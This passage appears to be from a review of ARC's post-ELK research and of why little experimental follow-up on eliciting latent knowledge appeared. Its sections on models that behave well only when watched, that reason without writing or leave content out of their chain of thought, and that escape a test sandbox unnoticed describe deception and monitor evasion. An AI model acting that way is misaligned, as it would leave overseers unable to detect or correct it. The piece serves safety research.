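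The final phase used networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep and accepted submissions until 17 October, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. In *Everything we tried*, the entrant 504aldo described reaching about tenth place partway through, using cumulants up to the third order and a quarter of the permitted computation, and listed 25 ideas that had not helped. ARC can now measure outside progress on part of its agenda, which it could not do with ELK proposals, but the contest networks are untrained and have random weights.

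### Networks that have learned something

ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case because every network starts out random. The inductive step would update the estimator after each step of training. Cumulant propagation doesn't do this, because it tracks small, low-order departures from a bell curve, and training can make particular high-order departures important. ARC has made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the final weights are trained.

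The difficulty appears even in tiny networks. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained models with 8 to 1,408 parameters. One family is trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | ARC's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 99.99% | Full |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less full |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial |

The 10-parameter model divides its possible inputs into a few regions and applies a simple formula in each. ARC checked the regions and calculated an error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate, with only a handful of operations. The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list, so this method doesn't work for the largest of the three models. ARC identified neurons in that model that track the largest number so far, and others that track the largest when one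 number is left out, but could not turn these findings into a good estimate of the model's accuracy. ARC would consider matching sampling on this model "a major research breakthrough".

### The no-coincidence principle

ARC expects trained networks to have explanations because of what the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the no-coincidence principle, the idea that a very unlikely pattern in mathematics has a reason. Winer's example is a random reversible circuit, one whose input can always be recovered from its output. If the circuit shuffles the possible strings of *N* bits at random, the chance that it leaves every string unchanged is 1 in (2ᴺ)!, or 1 in 40,320 for three bits. Anyone who found a large circuit that left every string unchanged would look for the reason, such as a second half that undoes the first.

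In 2025 ARC published a precise version, the computational no-coincidence conjecture. It concerns random reversible circuits on 3*n* bits. Such a circuit has 2²ⁿ inputs that end in *n* zeros, and each has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of producing an output that also ends in *n* zeros, so about 2ⁿ of them should. The chance that none does is about e^(−2ⁿ), or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵ for *n* = 10. ARC conjectured that whenever none does, a fast program can recognise the circuit as special if given a reasonably short piece of advice. To stop the program from accepting everything, the conjecture requires that for 99% of random circuits, no advice makes the program accept.

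In *Wide neural networks as a baseline for the computational no-coincidence conjecture* (2025), John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson looked for a version of the conjecture that uses neural networks. This requires random networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent, because otherwise an odd pattern in the outputs might not be surprising. They showed that wide random networks have this property exactly when the function applied at each neuron is nonlinear and averages zero over a bell curve. ReLU fails because its average is 0.399, but it works if that amount is subtracted. The result supplies a baseline for the conjecture but does not prove it.

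Even a proof would not show how to find the explanations. ARC therefore has a second version of the matching sampling principle, in which a program builds the explanation while the network trains, using about as much computation as the training. ARC thinks doubling the computation would be a small sacrifice to avoid a catastrophe.

### The plan in 2026

Winer's June 2026 overview describes how ARC hopes to align a powerful AI:

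1. Watch the model's training and detect structure as it forms in the weights.
2. Turn that structure into advice for a mechanistic estimator.
3. Use the estimator, with a description of the inputs the model will meet, to estimate the probability of catastrophe.
4. Train the model to make that estimate acceptably small.

ARC wants to watch training because the scrambling that defeats defenders in its backdoor game could also hide the structure of a finished network. An observer who watched the structure form would have seen it before it was scrambled.

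Winer says ARC has no complete account of what kinds of structure exist, how to write them down, or what an estimator should do with them. ARC's best guess involves compression. A short program containing the rules of some board games and a learning algorithm could in principle reproduce AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, but running it would take as long as the original training. Useful advice might therefore be a series of longer programs that run faster. Winer calls many of these thoughts "half-baked" and says ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. Winer adds that continued failure to find good small examples would be "a huge red flag".

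Another gap is that the estimators assume inputs with a known mathematical form, and nobody can write down a formula for real data such as what people ask a chatbot. ARC would allow sampling from such data to learn about the world, but not about the model. Winer's reason is that training may have shaped the model's weights to fool people, but nothing has shaped the world's data that way. ARC has spent little time on this problem, or on what the model should be aligned to, which Winer considers the most neglected part of the agenda.

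### Matolcsi's objections

In *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* (May 2025), Hilton recommended three critical posts by David Matolcsi, a researcher who had left ARC that January. Matolcsi's understanding was that people at ARC usually gave the ambitious plan a 10% to 20% chance of success. He thought the chance was much lower.

Matolcsi worried most about facts that have no explanation inside a network. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, so anyone explaining the network has to accept this pattern as a brute fact. But if they also accept "the model behaves well when asked to" as a brute fact, their explanation can't reveal that a model is behaving well only to avoid suspicion. Matolcsi knew of no good way to decide which patterns to accept as brute facts.

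A related objection was that the search for explanations could run out of computation before it reached anything to do with deception. A model might represent the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two. A search that favours deeper explanations could use its computation to rediscover gravity, which the model doesn't represent.

The third objection applies directly to the SmartVault. People often explain events by citing someone's goals, as when they expect a shop to have food because its employees are paid to stock the shelves. A good explanation of a complicated world probably has to include some reasoning of this kind. But "a competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond" explains the footage equally well whether the AI guards the diamond or puts a picture in front of the lens.

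An ARC researcher first replied that the strongest case for the work did not depend on the full plan, because a theory of explanations good enough to apply to neural networks would probably be useful for something. After further discussion, the researcher agreed that any realistic use in alignment would face the problem of brute facts.

By 2026 ARC had a more ambitious goal, which is to explain everything about a network that works in a purely computational setting, such as a game. When Matolcsi wrote the posts, ARC still thought it might have to accept the value of a chess queen as a learned average. It now hopes to calculate how much losing the queen lowers a model's chance of winning, and to do so more accurately than by playing games. The only facts it would still accept without explanation are those about outside data, and it wants these to be as simple as possible. "Obama follows Barack"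 is simple, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model, so it should have to follow from simpler facts. The search also no longer has to select what to explain, because π describes whatever structure the network has learned, and the estimator works out unstructured details when a question requires them.

This answers the first two objections in theory and makes it easier to tell whether ARC is failing. ARC acknowledges that it also makes the first task harder, because a failure to explain a network in a game can't be attributed to brute facts. ARC's reply to the third objection was narrower. It agreed that an AI that builds another AI may be unable to tell whether the new one is aligned, and said its agenda does not guarantee that all future systems will be aligned.

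### Christiano's return

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, and Hilton stayed as vice president of research. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. The goals are to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, to extend this to models trained on real data, and to answer questions about their behaviour that cannot be answered by sampling.

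Christiano presented ARC's work as a backup to existing methods of alignment and control. He put the chance that those methods break down before broadly superhuman AI at 20% to 30%, and thought ARC's approach was the most promising single alternative if they do. He estimated that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If the approach fails, he thought there was a significant probability that ARC would find out within 6 to 12 months. He did not say what result would count as failure, though *AlgZoo*'s 432-parameter model is an obvious test.

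Time may be short even on that schedule. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel published on 16 November 2026, Christiano said there was a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board, also thought no single current approach had more than a 50% chance of letting people control superintelligence.

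### How much of ELK remains

ARC's daily work no longer addresses most of the original problem. A random network has no knowledge to report, and a cumulant estimate involves no reporter, human labels or questions about the world. Even the full plan estimates how often a catastrophe detector goes off, which is useful only if the detector recognises catastrophes. *Competing with sampling* acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector could fool it, but mostly sets that problem aside. In the SmartVault, a detector that saw only the footage would not go off when the plan put the picture in front of the lens, and a perfect estimator would correctly predict that the detector almost never goes off.

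ARC had hoped to address this with anomaly detection, but has postponed that work. Winer still regards the difference between making the world good and making the user think it is good as a real technical problem that ARC's tools would have to solve.

ARC still refuses, as it did in 2021, to trust a model just because it does well on the cases people can check. Christiano gives an example close to the original question. If researchers understood why a model's answers are accurate in training, they might predict when the answers will stop being accurate, for instance because the model tells the truth only when it believes it is being trained. Such an explanation might also distinguish a reporter that is right because it looks up whether the diamond is there from one that is right because it predicts what people will believe. To do this, ARC would need to explain networks far larger than the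 32-parameter model it more or less understands.

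## Proposed explanations for the small amount of follow-up

ARC's 2022 contest drew many people to ELK. Far fewer went on to test it on real models, though the number depends on which work is counted.

### Counting the experiments

By one count, there were 21 main experiments between December 2022 and late 2026 on truth probes, models with planted knowledge, training with weak or no labels, and anomaly detection.

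| Year | Number | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | Burns, Ye and colleagues |
| 2023 | 7 | Roger; Levinstein and Herrmann; Farquhar and colleagues; the paper on label imbalance in CCS; Mallen and colleagues; Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues; Burns, Izmailov and colleagues |
| 2024 | 2 | Laurito and colleagues; Schouten, Bloem and colleagues |
| 2025 | 4 | Schouten and Bloem; Johnston and colleagues; Wen and colleagues; Cywiński and colleagues |
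| 2026 | 7 | Shrivastava, Canavan, Dietz, Harris and von Klinski, each with colleagues; Jayabahu; Cooney |

This selection leaves out theoretical papers, short blog updates, and ARC's own experiments on rare outputs and random networks. Several of the 2026 papers are about detecting lies, which is close to ELK but isn't the problem ARC posed. With numbers this small, a change from two to four could easily be chance. Counting citations of ARC's report would be a worse measure, because a paper can cite ELK as motivation without testing any reporter.

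Few groups published more than one of these experiments. EleutherAI published two, as did Schouten and Bloem. The three papers on label-free training, by Wen, Shrivastava, Canavan and their colleagues, had overlapping authors. Collin Burns or Fabien Roger took part in at least six of the 21 experiments.

### Estimates of staff

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) is part of a yearly series that lists active research programmes and gives rough estimates of how many people work full-time on each. The table compares its figures with the previous year's.

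| Area | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Improving models' outputs by further training, for example on human feedback | About 1,000 | Over 1,000 |
| Evaluating what models can and tend to do | About 63 | Over 100 |
| Reverse-engineering networks | About 80 | Over 100 |
| EleutherAI's interpretability group | About 12, plus some 50 part-time volunteers | 6 |

An estimated two or three people worked on measurement tampering at Redwood in 2023. In the 2025 edition, the entry on ARC's programme, *Heuristic explanations*, gives an estimate of between 1 and 10 people. It lists four outputs, none of which is an experiment on ELK. One is Matolcsi's criticism of the programme, and another is the paper by Dunbar and Aaronson, who worked outside ARC.

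These figures are very rough. The reviewers used only public information, spent about an hour on each entry in 2024, and described themselves as non-specialists in almost all the areas. They also changed some categories between editions, so the apparent growth in reverse-engineering may partly reflect a broader definition. But the difference between ten people and a thousand is too large to be an artefact of the method.

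Papers from the largest companies show a similar imbalance. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 technical safety papers published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Three were mainly about honest AI, meaning systems that accurately communicate their beliefs and reasoning, compared with 19 about mechanistic interpretability and 31 about improving human feedback. The count omits unpublished work and assigns each paper to a single category. The researchers also corrected an earlier version, in which faulty code had excluded relevant papers.

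Researchers seldom write down why they did not run an experiment, so most explanations for the small amount of follow-up are inferences. Each can be tested by asking when and where work should have appeared if that explanation were true.

### Weak models and missing answers

Christiano thought in 2022 that existing models posed no hard cases of ELK, and Burns's guess about the models in the CCS experiment suggests the same. If weak models were the obstacle, experiments should have become more common as models improved.

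The number rose from two in 2024 to seven in 2026, but it had already been seven in 2023. The low point came in 2024, which the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* called "a big year for capabilities". That year, models improved from chance to doctoral level on a test of hard science questions.

The experiments also didn't depend on the strongest models. Farquhar and colleagues used a model with 70 billion parameters in 2023, and the largest models that Canavan, Dietz and their colleagues used in 2026 were the same size, though more capable. Probes need access to activations, which companies rarely give outsiders for their best models. Advances in those models therefore mainly helped the companies' own researchers.

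Simple experiments were possible from the start. The six models in the CCS experiment were all available before ARC published its report, and Redwood's model for predicting sensor readings had only 350 million parameters. The weakness of the available models can explain why nobody tested a predictor whose concepts are alien to people, but it doesn't explain why so few people tried probes and penalties on the models they had.

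The lack of correct answers is a separate obstacle, and better models can make it worse, because they know more things that nobody can check. But experimenters did not need better models to withhold answers or plant facts in a model.

### A standard without partial credit

Under ARC's worst-case standard, a method fails if it has even one plausible counterexample. A probe that recovers 75% of the gap between a bad method and a good one would fail, although the result would be publishable in machine learning. The contest participant who wanted to rank proposals by how much they reduce risk was objecting to this standard. The standard may also have discouraged experimenters, but this is an inference, and ARC itself had encouraged them to test the simplest approaches.

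Anomaly detection stayed small even though it had a score, datasets, software and a list of projects, which is evidence against the lack of a score as the explanation. EleutherAI gave this work a lower priority after its detectors failed on a second model.

Weak-to-strong training fits the explanation better. It has a single score, and it attracted theoretical work and a further project at Anthropic. But it also came from OpenAI and resembled the way companies already trained their models. A score probably helped, but it wasn't enough to build a field when the methods performed poorly.

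ARC's prizes may also have contributed. In 2022, ARC paid for written proposals but offered no comparable prize for experiments, so entrants had a financial reason to write arguments rather than run experiments. ARC's 2026 contest rewarded working programs, but for a task that no longer involved ELK directly.

### The criticism of CCS

CCS was the first well-known experiment in this area, and within a year of its publication several papers had criticized it. The team at Google DeepMind doubted that the method would directly help with alignment. A newcomer who read these criticisms in early 2024 had good reason to work on something else. This may help explain why the number of experiments fell from seven in 2023 to two in 2024, though it is an inference about motives.

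However, both of the 2024 experiments were about truth probes. Laurito and colleagues tried to repair the fault that the DeepMind team had found, and Schouten and colleagues studied how context affects such probes. The criticism gave both groups something to work on. If it had put people off entirely, experiments on truth probes should have been the first to stop.

Criticism of CCS seems to have affected the choice of methods more than the amount of follow-up. EleutherAI started its project by building on CCS, but got its best results on quirky models from probes trained with labels. In 2025, Wen and colleagues returned to training without labels, using a different kind of consistency and treating CCS as a baseline. Researchers continued to work on label-free methods despite the criticism, although Canavan and colleagues later found that newer ones had some of the same faults.

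### People who left or moved

ARC had only two researchers, Christiano and Xu, when the contest opened. Its evaluations team, which tested models for dangerous abilities, grew faster than the group working on ELK and had about 13 full-time staff in 2023. Late that year the team became METR, a separate organisation. The split probably did little to slow work on ELK, because the evaluations staff had been doing different work.

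Christiano became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute in April 2024. He returned to lead ARC in 2026, but according to *Returning to ARC* he still spends one day a week at the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In May 2024, OpenAI broke up its superalignment team, which had run the weak-to-strong experiments and had about 30 people by the 2023 estimate. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had just left the company. EleutherAI's interpretability group halved around the same time.

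The year with the fewest experiments was also a year of upheaval, so the dates fit this explanation as well as they fit the criticism of CCS, but the details fit less well. ARC published more in the months after Christiano moved to government than it had before, including the work on surprise accounting, backdoors and rare outputs. The six people listed at EleutherAI in 2024 included Mallen, Johnston and Nora Belrose, who all co-wrote its papers on quirky models. The group said it cut back on anomaly detection because the results were discouraging.

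Some researchers also kept working on the subject when they moved to new organizations. Burns worked on it at Berkeley, OpenAI and Anthropic, and Roger moved from measurement tampering to label-free training. Because two people took part in more than a quarter of the experiments, departures can delay work in the field, but they can't explain why so few contest entrants began experimenting.

### Similar work under other names

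Only one of the 21 experiments, by Mallen and colleagues, has the phrase "eliciting latent knowledge" in its title. Others used terms such as knowledge discovery, measurement tampering, secret knowledge and lie detection. Anyone who judged the follow-up by searching for ARC's phrase would miss nearly all of it.

The counts of company papers have the same problem. Under the narrowest reading, only 3 of the 80 papers in Delaney and colleagues' survey are relevant (4%), the ones on honest AI. The survey defines mechanistic interpretability as building tools that turn a model's weights into concepts describing its beliefs and reasoning, which is close to what ARC wanted from a reporter. Including those papers raises the share to 22 of 80, or 28%. The survey also discusses OpenAI's "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" under human feedback, although "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" presents its experiment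 as a way to study problems like ELK. Including all the human feedback papers as well raises the share to 66%.

The broad figure is much too high, because an experiment bears on ELK only if it includes questions that an overseer would get wrong. Most work on human feedback assumes that people can judge the outputs, perhaps with help, and research on how a network represents a concept often involves no overseer.

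Some of the work published under other names meets this condition, including Redwood's tampering datasets and OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments. Including such work makes the field several times larger by number of papers, but it is still small compared with interpretability or evaluations.

ELK also remains a motive for other work. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists ontology identification among the hoped-for benefits of reverse-engineering networks. The entry on *Heuristic explanations* mentions ELK only in its list of related topics. Researchers in both areas can make progress on their main task for years without testing whether it helps with ELK.

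### Reading what models write

Since late 2024, developers have trained models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. An overseer, usually another AI model, can read this chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. This takes much less work than ELK because it requires no probe and no access to activations. If a model writes that it plans to cover the camera, nobody has to translate its concepts.

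*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called monitoring models' written reasoning a promising but fragile opportunity and recommended investing in it alongside other methods. Its main argument was that a language model processes each piece of text through a fixed number of layers, so any reasoning with more consecutive steps than that has to pass through the text the model writes. The most serious harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, would probably need long planning, so Korbak and colleagues expected much of that planning to be visible.

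Reading a model's chain of thought worked well at first. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that it could be far more effective than watching only the model's actions and outputs. As late as March 2026, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor.

Researchers might naturally prefer overseeing models through their written reasoning to working on ELK. One contest participant persuaded a friend to come to Berkeley to work on ELK, and the friend was soon at Anthropic, working on this kind of oversight instead. But one case doesn't show a general trend, and the participant did not say why the friend changed subjects.

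Long written reasoning became common too late to be the main explanation. It can't account for the shortage of experiments in 2022 or most of 2024. If it had drawn people away afterwards, the number of experiments should have fallen in 2025 and 2026, but it rose. It may have attracted people who would otherwise have made the number rise faster, but the counts aren't enough to tell.

It is also only a partial substitute, because latent knowledge is by definition missing from a model's output. The SmartVault's predictor produces only video, so there would be no text to read.

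### Why written reasoning is becoming less useful

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, found that this substitute is getting weaker. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are declining. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening "faster than we anticipated".

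In the most relevant result, models had to solve maths problems without writing any working. The hardest problems that earlier models could solve would take a strong competition student about 6 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI had no data on how often models leave content out without being asked.

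In another test, models were told to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Counting the 64% of runs in which the model refused, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

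The sandbox result shows that watching actions is not a dependable fallback if written reasoning becomes less informative. It does not show that written reasoning is failing, because the monitor couldn't see the reasoning. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that takes long reasoning or is hard to hide, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse on its own.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, looked for the causes by measuring how well models reason without writing and how well they can control what they write. Models reasoned better without writing as their perplexity fell, that is, as they got better at predicting ordinary text. Some changes to the network's design also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text produced by other models could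 increase control over the written reasoning. Wang and colleagues called both measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but concluded that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor by reading their chain of thought.

This is a serious problem for the method because developers aim to lower perplexity when they first train a model, so they can't easily avoid the side effect without giving up some of the progress they want. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link and cites reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes information through some of its layers repeatedly. Such a network can take more consecutive steps before writing anything, which weakens the argument that long reasoning must appear in the text.

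Outside researchers had noticed the change in Astra by September. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) reported these researchers' concern that the model reasons less in visible text. Constantin also noted that OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote the 2025 paper asking developers to report such changes.

Two papers from October 2026 make the outlook less certain. *Monitorability Is Trainable* describes a training method that largely restored the usefulness of written reasoning in models where other training had damaged it. The method also made safety-related behaviour easier to predict in undamaged models, both from their written reasoning and from probes on their activations. Developers may therefore be able to slow the decline in monitorability by training against it. *The First Few Tokens Matter* cautions that researchers have not settled whether models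 with more control over their reasoning are harder to monitor.

The 40-minute result is both a warning and an opportunity for ELK. A model that solves such a problem in its activations has worked out intermediate facts that it never writes down, and mathematicians can check many of them. That would give experimenters latent knowledge that nobody planted and correct answers to grade against. According to draganover, OpenAI and Anthropic are both discussing how to move beyond monitoring the chain of thought. If the convenience of that monitoring was holding back work on activations, that work should now grow.

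### Whether researchers chose the right problems

These explanations don't settle whether the small amount of follow-up was a mistake. Christiano believes the safety community undervalues ARC's type of work. In *Returning to ARC* he divides most alignment research into three areas: shaping what models learn from training, preventing them from causing harm, and detecting when they are misaligned. He thinks all three are worthwhile but could fail together. Very capable models might learn to do whatever training rewards regardless of the details, and people might be unable to recognise malicious behaviour even when somebody points it out.

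In that case, he argues, existing research would only delay the problem, probably by months or years rather than decades. Researchers would spend that time on emergencies and have little attention left for an ambitious new approach, so somebody should develop one beforehand. He also doubts that researchers would learn how to replace the current methods by watching them fail. The post is also a recruitment notice for ARC, which is a reason to treat its estimates with some caution, but not to dismiss the argument.

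Christiano made much of the case against his own position in a reply to a reader. He thinks it fairly likely that existing methods could work all the way to broadly superhuman AI but that people will apply them too poorly to prevent a takeover. He called this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC. If the argument is right, an additional researcher does more good by improving ordinary training or monitoring than by looking for a replacement. The reader was less confident in the existing methods and thought research in all three areas was too immature for anyone to speak of techniques that might scale.

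Researchers who turned to more tractable problems could also cite the limited results of those who didn't. EleutherAI found no anomaly detector that worked across models, and ARC still can't fully explain some very small trained networks. After building its tampering datasets, Redwood put more people into AI control, in which researchers assume that a model may be misaligned and test whether safeguards would stop it. According to the 2023 estimates, about ten people there worked on control and two or three on tampering. Control experiments produce a clear result without anyone having to establish what a model knows. Redwood may have favored control for this reason, but it did not say so.

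Researchers' choices depend on commercial incentives as well as tractability. Delaney and colleagues point out that companies have commercial reasons to prefer some safety research. Training on human feedback, for example, began as a safety technique but also made chatbots more useful. They expected research on systems that are safe by design, for instance because of formal proofs, to progress slowly without outside funding. ARC's mathematical programme is closer to such research than to anything companies can use in their products today, so the shortage of people working on it is only weak evidence that it is a bad idea.

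The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Christiano now thinks the large majority of alignment work should go toward understanding AI systems scientifically, with a little effort going to fundamentally new methods. By the estimates above, moving ten researchers to heuristic explanations would at least double the number working on them, and would take about 1% of the people who work on improving models' outputs. The case for a modest expansion is therefore fairly strong even if the research has a low chance of success. But those researchers would be studying how to explain networks, so the expansion would not by itself produce more experiments on ELK.
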